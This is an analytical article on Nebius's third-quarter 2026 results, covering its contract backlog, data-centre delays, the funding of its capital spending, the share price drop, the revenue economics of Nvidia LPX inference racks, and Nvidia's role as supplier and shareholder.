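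The one-time revenue also affects the profit figures. 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026), a Chinese report on the results and the shareholder letter, gives an operating profit of $50.4 million. Without the one-time revenue, Nebius would have made an operating loss, unless that revenue came with more than about $275 million of costs. Interest of $112.5 million and a one-time charge of $49.5 million for converting bonds into shares helped turn the operating profit into a net loss of $37.5 million. Nebius shows a net profit of $393.3 million for the first nine months, but that includes a $780.6 million gain from revaluing its stakes in other companies.

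Most of Nebius's future revenue will come from contracts it has already signed. According to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность* (2026), Nebius's remaining contract obligations, meaning work ordered but not yet delivered, were about $38.7 billion on 30 September, up from $37.5 billion three months earlier.

That is a small increase for a company that says it has signed more than $12 billion of contracts since the start of the third quarter. Nebius delivered at most $1 billion of work in the quarter, so new contracts could have added only about $2 billion to the September total, unless customers cancelled existing ones. Nebius presumably signed most of the $12 billion in October and early November. The December figure should show whether that is right.

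Two customers account for most of the total. TechInformed puts the September 2025 Microsoft contract at $17.4 billion to $19.4 billion. Two months later, Nebius (2025) announced an agreement with Meta for about $3 billion over five years, and said in its shareholder letter that only a shortage of capacity had kept the contract from being larger. In March 2026, Meta agreed to buy another $12 billion of dedicated capacity, and up to $15 billion more of capacity that Nebius doesn't sell to other customers. The three contracts total more than $32 billion without their optional parts, and Nebius has already delivered some of what they cover.

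Nebius is trying to widen this base. It signed its first multi-year agreements with the business software companies Databricks, Datadog, Palantir and Snowflake, according to 金融界. Companies like these build AI features into their products and could well buy fast inference. But 金融界 doesn't specify what they bought, and they may only have rented graphics processors.

### Why Nebius wants inference customers

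Nebius is vulnerable because it relies on two very large customers, Microsoft and Meta. Both build their own data centres and could decide they no longer need Nebius when their contracts end. They also buy capacity by the megawatt, which any well-funded competitor can offer. By contrast, developers who use Token Factory buy a finished service, so Nebius can charge them for the software as well as the hardware.

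Nebius has bought several companies to build up this service. Tavily, the search service for agents, brings in developers who might also need a model. Eigen AI specialises in making models run more efficiently. Clarifai began in image recognition and later sold a platform for running models. Nebius bought Inferize in October, adding more engineers who work on the same problem.

Apart from Tavily, these purchases should mainly help Nebius get more tokens out of each machine. This is very valuable when power is scarce, because if better software lets a rack produce 30% more tokens, Nebius can sell 30% more without waiting for a new building or grid connection. The gain applies as much to graphics processors as to LPX, and so far Nebius has far more graphics processors.

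LPX is a small part of this plan, judging by press coverage of the third quarter. 金融界 and ServerNews both wrote at length about contracts, prepayments and capital spending, but neither mentioned LPX or Token Factory. The omission is understandable, since investors can calculate little about a service that has no launch date or price.

Nebius also has little trouble selling capacity through ordinary contracts. On the second-quarter call, chief executive Arkady Volozh described four AI cloud contracts worth an average of more than $1 billion each, 金融界 reported in August. Management said it could have committed all of its planned 2027 capacity on the same terms. Nebius could instead rent any megawatt it reserves for LPX to a customer who would sign for years and pay much of the price in advance.

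### The shortage of finished data centres

Nebius is short of buildings with working power. Outside landlords are late in finishing some of the data centres it plans to lease, and part of its capacity is delayed until the first half of 2027. *Bauverzug* (2026), a German market report, attributes the delays to missing power connections. ServerNews lists the later stages of the New Jersey project among the delayed sites. Nebius supplies Microsoft from New Jersey, so the delay affects its largest contract, although management says the customer agreements remain in force.

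Because of the delays, Nebius expects 2026 revenue at the low end of its range of $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion. Analysts had expected about $3.37 billion. Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* puts revenue for the first nine months at $1.96 billion, so Nebius needs about $1.04 billion in the fourth quarter to reach $3.0 billion. That is almost 60% more than its third-quarter revenue excluding one-time revenue, so even the low end depends on new capacity opening on time.

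The year-end target of $7 billion to $9 billion in run-rate revenue, which Nebius still expected to meet in August, looks harder to reach. If Nebius calculates run-rate revenue by multiplying December's revenue by 12, it needs at least $583 million that month to reach the low end. That is more than half of what the forecast implies for the whole quarter. A large site opening in late November could make this possible, but a January opening would be too late.

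Nebius forecasts revenue of $12 billion to $13 billion for 2027, about four times as much as in 2026. It says it has contracts for 4 gigawatts of power and aims for 5 gigawatts by the end of this year. Contracted power is only a right to future electricity, and a site also needs a grid connection, a building, cooling and chips before it earns anything. Four more sites began generating revenue during the third quarter.

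A few LPX racks need little power compared with a contract the size of Microsoft's, so the delays don't rule out a launch, but they do affect where and when it can happen. LPX racks have to stand close to Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, and Nebius has strong reasons to give the first finished halls with those racks to customers who have already paid. If a hall opens two months late, Nebius can easily postpone a service for developers who have no signed contract.

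### How customers and lenders pay for the growth

Nebius spent $15.43 billion on capital equipment in the first nine months of 2026, including $7.30 billion in the third quarter. It now expects to spend about $27 billion for the full year, up from an earlier forecast of $20 billion to $25 billion, which would require around $11.6 billion in the fourth quarter. It expects to spend $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027. It held $7.43 billion in cash at the end of September.

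Customers provide much of the difference by paying part of a contract before Nebius has built the capacity, and Nebius uses these prepayments to buy the equipment. According to Volozh, prepayments on third-quarter contracts covered more than 100% of the related capital spending, compared with 50% to 60% in the second quarter. 东方财富网's *Nebius第三季度客户预付款覆盖相关资本开支逾100% 2027年资本开支计划达400亿至450亿美元* (2026) reports that contracts with a prepayment made up more than 90% of third-quarter contract value.

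Few companies get customers to pay for their facilities in advance, and these terms are good evidence of real demand. ServerNews notes that the 100% figure applies only to contracts that meet certain criteria. The share is lower across the whole company. Nebius expects prepayments of about $10 billion in 2026 and $17 billion to $20 billion in 2027, which would cover 38% to 50% of that year's capital spending.

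Nebius records customer prepayments as a liability until it delivers the service, and these contract liabilities grew by $7.83 billion in nine months. When it delivers, it books revenue but receives no new cash for the part the customer has already paid. Nebius will therefore have already collected and spent the cash for some of the revenue in the $12 billion to $13 billion forecast for 2027.

Borrowing is the other main source of funding. Lenders will accept a contract with a financially strong customer such as Microsoft as security because they expect the customer to pay. Nebius expects prepayments and loans of this kind to cover 75% to 85% of its capital spending in 2027. Its forecasts imply roughly the following funding split:

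| Source of money for 2027 | Amount | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Customer prepayments | $17–20 billion | Nebius's forecast |
| Loans secured on contracts with strong customers | about $10–21 billion | Calculated from the forecasts |
| Cash, other borrowing or new shares | about $6–11 billion | Calculated from the forecasts |

ServerNews includes Nebius's own cash in the 75% to 85%, which would leave even less of the remainder explained. 金融界 and 东方财富网 both exclude that cash, and their version is more plausible.

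LPX racks for Token Factory don't fit this method of funding well. Most developers on a serverless endpoint pay for tokens as they use them rather than prepaying for years of service, so a lender can't treat their payments as it would a Microsoft contract. Unless a large customer reserves LPX capacity in advance, Nebius will probably have to pay for the racks from the funds in the last row of the table, where money is tightest.

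### Why the shares fell

Nebius's shares dropped about 10% before the market opened on 12 November. 东方财富网's *新云厂商Nebius下调营收预期 巨额资本开支引发市场担忧 股价重挫20%* (2026) reports that they were down as much as 20% during the day, and attributes the fall to slow capacity growth and doubts about funding and returns. By the close on Monday, 16 November, the shares had fallen from $154.69 to $107.13, a loss of 30.7% in three trading days.

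Investors were reacting to less revenue than they expected this year and much more spending next year. At the forecast levels, Nebius will spend more than three dollars in 2027 for every dollar of revenue. It does not expect to break even before tax until the fourth quarter of that year. Phillips cites a Barron's report that analysts see the spending as the problem and consider demand sound. They disagree widely about what the company is worth. D.A. Davidson halved its price target to $125, while Citi lowered its target to $215, still about twice the market price.

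Some of the fall had little to do with Nebius. AI shares had already declined in the week before the results, and Nebius's competitor CoreWeave lost 6.1% on the Monday.

A lower share price matters to the business because Nebius sells new shares to raise money. In November 2025 it announced a programme for selling them gradually on the stock market. To raise $1 billion, it would have to sell about 6.5 million shares at $154.69 each, but about 9.3 million at $107.13. That is 44% more shares for the same money, which leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. This gives management a reason to prefer projects that customers pay for in advance, and makes an LPX service without prepayments harder to justify.

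### What LPX would have to earn

The third-quarter contracts provide a standard for judging LPX. They bring in more than $25 million a year for each megawatt, up from $20 million to $25 million in the second quarter. Token Factory sells tokens rather than megawatts, but the conversion is simple:

tokens per second needed per megawatt = yearly revenue per megawatt ÷ (price per token × seconds in a year × share of capacity sold)

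If Nebius sells LPX output at $3 per million tokens and customers use 60% of the racks' capacity, each megawatt would need to be able to produce about 440,000 tokens per second to match the contracts' revenue per megawatt. At the record speed of 3,400 tokens per second, that means generating about 130 answers at once.

The result depends heavily on the price. The table uses $25 million a year throughout. Three of the prices are based on Token Factory's November list: the output prices of GPT-OSS 120B and GLM 5.3, and GLM 5.3's output price with an assumed $10 premium for speed.

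| Price per million output tokens | 30% sold | 60% sold | 90% sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 (GPT-OSS 120B) | 4,400,000 | 2,200,000 | 1,470,000 |
| $3.00 | 880,000 | 440,000 | 290,000 |
| $4.40 (GLM 5.3) | 600,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| $14.40 (GLM 5.3 with premium) | 180,000 | 92,000 | 61,000 |
| $30.00 | 88,000 | 44,000 | 29,000 |

The share of capacity that Nebius sells matters as much as the price. A customer with a capacity contract generally pays for its megawatts whether or not it uses them. Developers, though, send most of their requests during working hours, and Nebius has to keep some capacity free for busy periods, especially on a service it sells for its speed. A new endpoint for one or two models could easily start with less than 30% of its capacity sold.

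Outsiders cannot yet compare these numbers with LPX's real output because Nvidia has not published tokens per second per megawatt for any model that Token Factory is known to be putting on the racks. Nvidia's projected 35-fold gain is relative to an older system, so it doesn't provide that figure.

ServeTheHome reported 11,000 tokens per second for one LPX rack running Gemma 4 31B, which is the closest thing to a real figure. If that is the rack's total for all users, Nebius would need 40 racks per megawatt to reach 440,000 tokens per second, and each rack would have to run on 25 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the graphics processors beside it. A liquid-cooled rack with 256 processors almost certainly draws several times as much.

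At an assumed 150 kilowatts per rack, a megawatt would power between six and seven racks, which would produce about 73,000 tokens per second. To match its contracts, Nebius would have to charge around $18 per million tokens for a model that ordinary providers sell for $0.11, and few customers would pay that. But the figure of 11,000 tokens per second per rack may be the speed for a single user, and a rack serving many users at once could produce far more. At ten times the output, the price would fall to $1.80. Whether LPX is a good business on small models could therefore depend on what the 11,000 figure measures.

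### Income from input tokens

Nebius charges for the conversation that an agent sends with each call as well as for the output. Suppose a call to GLM 5.3 has 100,000 input tokens, 96% of them cached, and 800 output tokens. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal $1.40 per million tokens, Nebius charges about 1.9 cents for the input and 0.35 cents for the output.

Counting both input and output charges, Nebius earns about $28 per million output tokens, even without a premium for speed. At 60% use, the output it needs falls from 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt to about 47,000. Agents with long contexts are therefore much better customers for LPX than they appear from output prices alone.

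LPX doesn't necessarily earn the difference, because graphics processors process the input and Nebius could collect the same input revenue on an ordinary endpoint. LPX adds value only if it attracts customers who would otherwise go elsewhere, or if customers pay more for faster answers. Given the efficiency advantage that Tschand and colleagues estimated for graphics processors at slower speeds, an LPX endpoint could need up to about double the revenue per token to earn as much per megawatt as an ordinary endpoint with steady demand.

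### The cost of the racks

Revenue per megawatt is a fair comparison only if a megawatt of LPX costs about as much to build as a megawatt of graphics processors. Nebius says revenue from comparable contracts of one to three years pays back the investment in 19 months, down from 22 in the second quarter. At $25 million per megawatt a year, 19 months of revenue is about $40 million, a rough estimate of the capital cost per megawatt. Under its 2027 plan, Nebius expects to spend $40 billion to $45 billion and add more than a gigawatt, which suggests a similar cost.

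Neither Nvidia nor Nebius has published a price for an LPX rack. If a megawatt of combined LPX and Vera Rubin capacity cost $60 million, Nebius would need $38 million a year in revenue to recover its investment equally fast. At $3 per million tokens and 60% use, the required output would rise from 440,000 to about 670,000 tokens per second.

Nebius also has to pay for electricity, staff and the work of preparing each model for the LPUs. These costs are probably higher per megawatt for a service with many small customers than for a single tenant that runs its own software.

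LPX could fall short of the standard without hurting Nebius much. Suppose Nebius gives the service 10 megawatts, about 1% of the capacity it plans to add in 2027. At the contract rate, they would bring in $250 million a year, or 2% of the revenue forecast for 2027. If LPX earned only half as much, Nebius would forgo $125 million a year. It may be reasonable to accept that loss to learn to run a new kind of hardware and win customers who don't depend on Microsoft's or Meta's plans, but those would be poor reasons to build 200 megawatts.

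LPX probably won't change Nebius's results much in 2027. Even if 25 megawatts of LPX earned the full contract rate, it would bring in only about 5% of revenue. The useful signs in the next few quarters will be whether a customer prepays for LPX capacity and whether Nebius orders more racks after seeing real traffic.

### Nvidia as supplier and shareholder

Nvidia sells Nebius its graphics processors and will sell it the LPX racks. It also owns part of Nebius, having invested $2 billion in March 2026, five months before the LPX announcement. By then it was also planning to invest in Groq, the other early adopter.

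Nvidia benefits as an investor when Nebius gets good publicity, and as a chip company when a well-known cloud adopts its new product. None of this is improper, but it makes Nebius's choice of LPX weaker evidence of the system's merits than an order from a cloud in which Nvidia had no stake and planned none.

More broadly, critics say Nvidia's investments in its own customers make demand for its chips look stronger than it would if those customers had to find all the money elsewhere. Nvidia puts money into a cloud company, which uses it to buy Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia books the sale as revenue. In the late 1990s, telecoms equipment makers lent money to their customers and took heavy losses when those customers failed.

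Nvidia rejects the comparison. When it invested the same amount in CoreWeave in January 2026, Jensen Huang argued that the money was a small part of what CoreWeave would have to raise and that it made no sense to call the arrangement circular.

For Nebius, the numbers mostly support Huang. Nvidia's $2 billion investment equals about 7% of Nebius's capital spending for 2026, and about 3% for 2026 and 2027 combined. Customers have put in much more, with contract liabilities rising by almost four times Nvidia's investment over nine months. Microsoft and Meta, the largest customers, earn their money from businesses that don't rely on Nvidia's funding. If Nvidia had never invested, Nebius would probably still be buying most of the same chips.

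However, Nvidia's stake has a larger effect than its size suggests. Shareholders take the first losses if a company gets into trouble, so lenders are willing to lend more to a company with more share capital. Nebius had $14 billion of long-term debt at the end of September. Nvidia's investment also suggests to lenders and customers that Nebius will get chips when they are scarce. The effect is hard to quantify, but Nvidia's $2 billion probably helped Nebius raise considerably more than that.

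The complaint about dependence is harder to answer, because Nebius is adding another product that only Nvidia sells. If it relied on several suppliers, it could use one company's offer to bargain with another. Nebius's break-even forecast also depends on how soon Nvidia releases new chips. The forecast spreads the cost of computing hardware over five years, so $10 billion of equipment costs $2 billion a year. If new Nvidia chips make the old ones hard to rent out after four years, the yearly cost rises to $2.5 billion.

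In return for depending more on Nvidia, Nebius gets the hardware that large customers mostly ask for. A cloud provider that can't get enough of it loses those customers to one that can. The extra dependence from a few LPX racks is small compared with that risk.

Token Factory also gives Nebius more freedom to choose hardware than its capacity contracts do. If Cerebras or AMD offered cheaper fast generation, Nebius could run the same endpoint on their hardware without customers having to change their code. It would have less freedom to switch if customers had chosen the service for LPX's particular speed, or if Nvidia, as a shareholder, might object.
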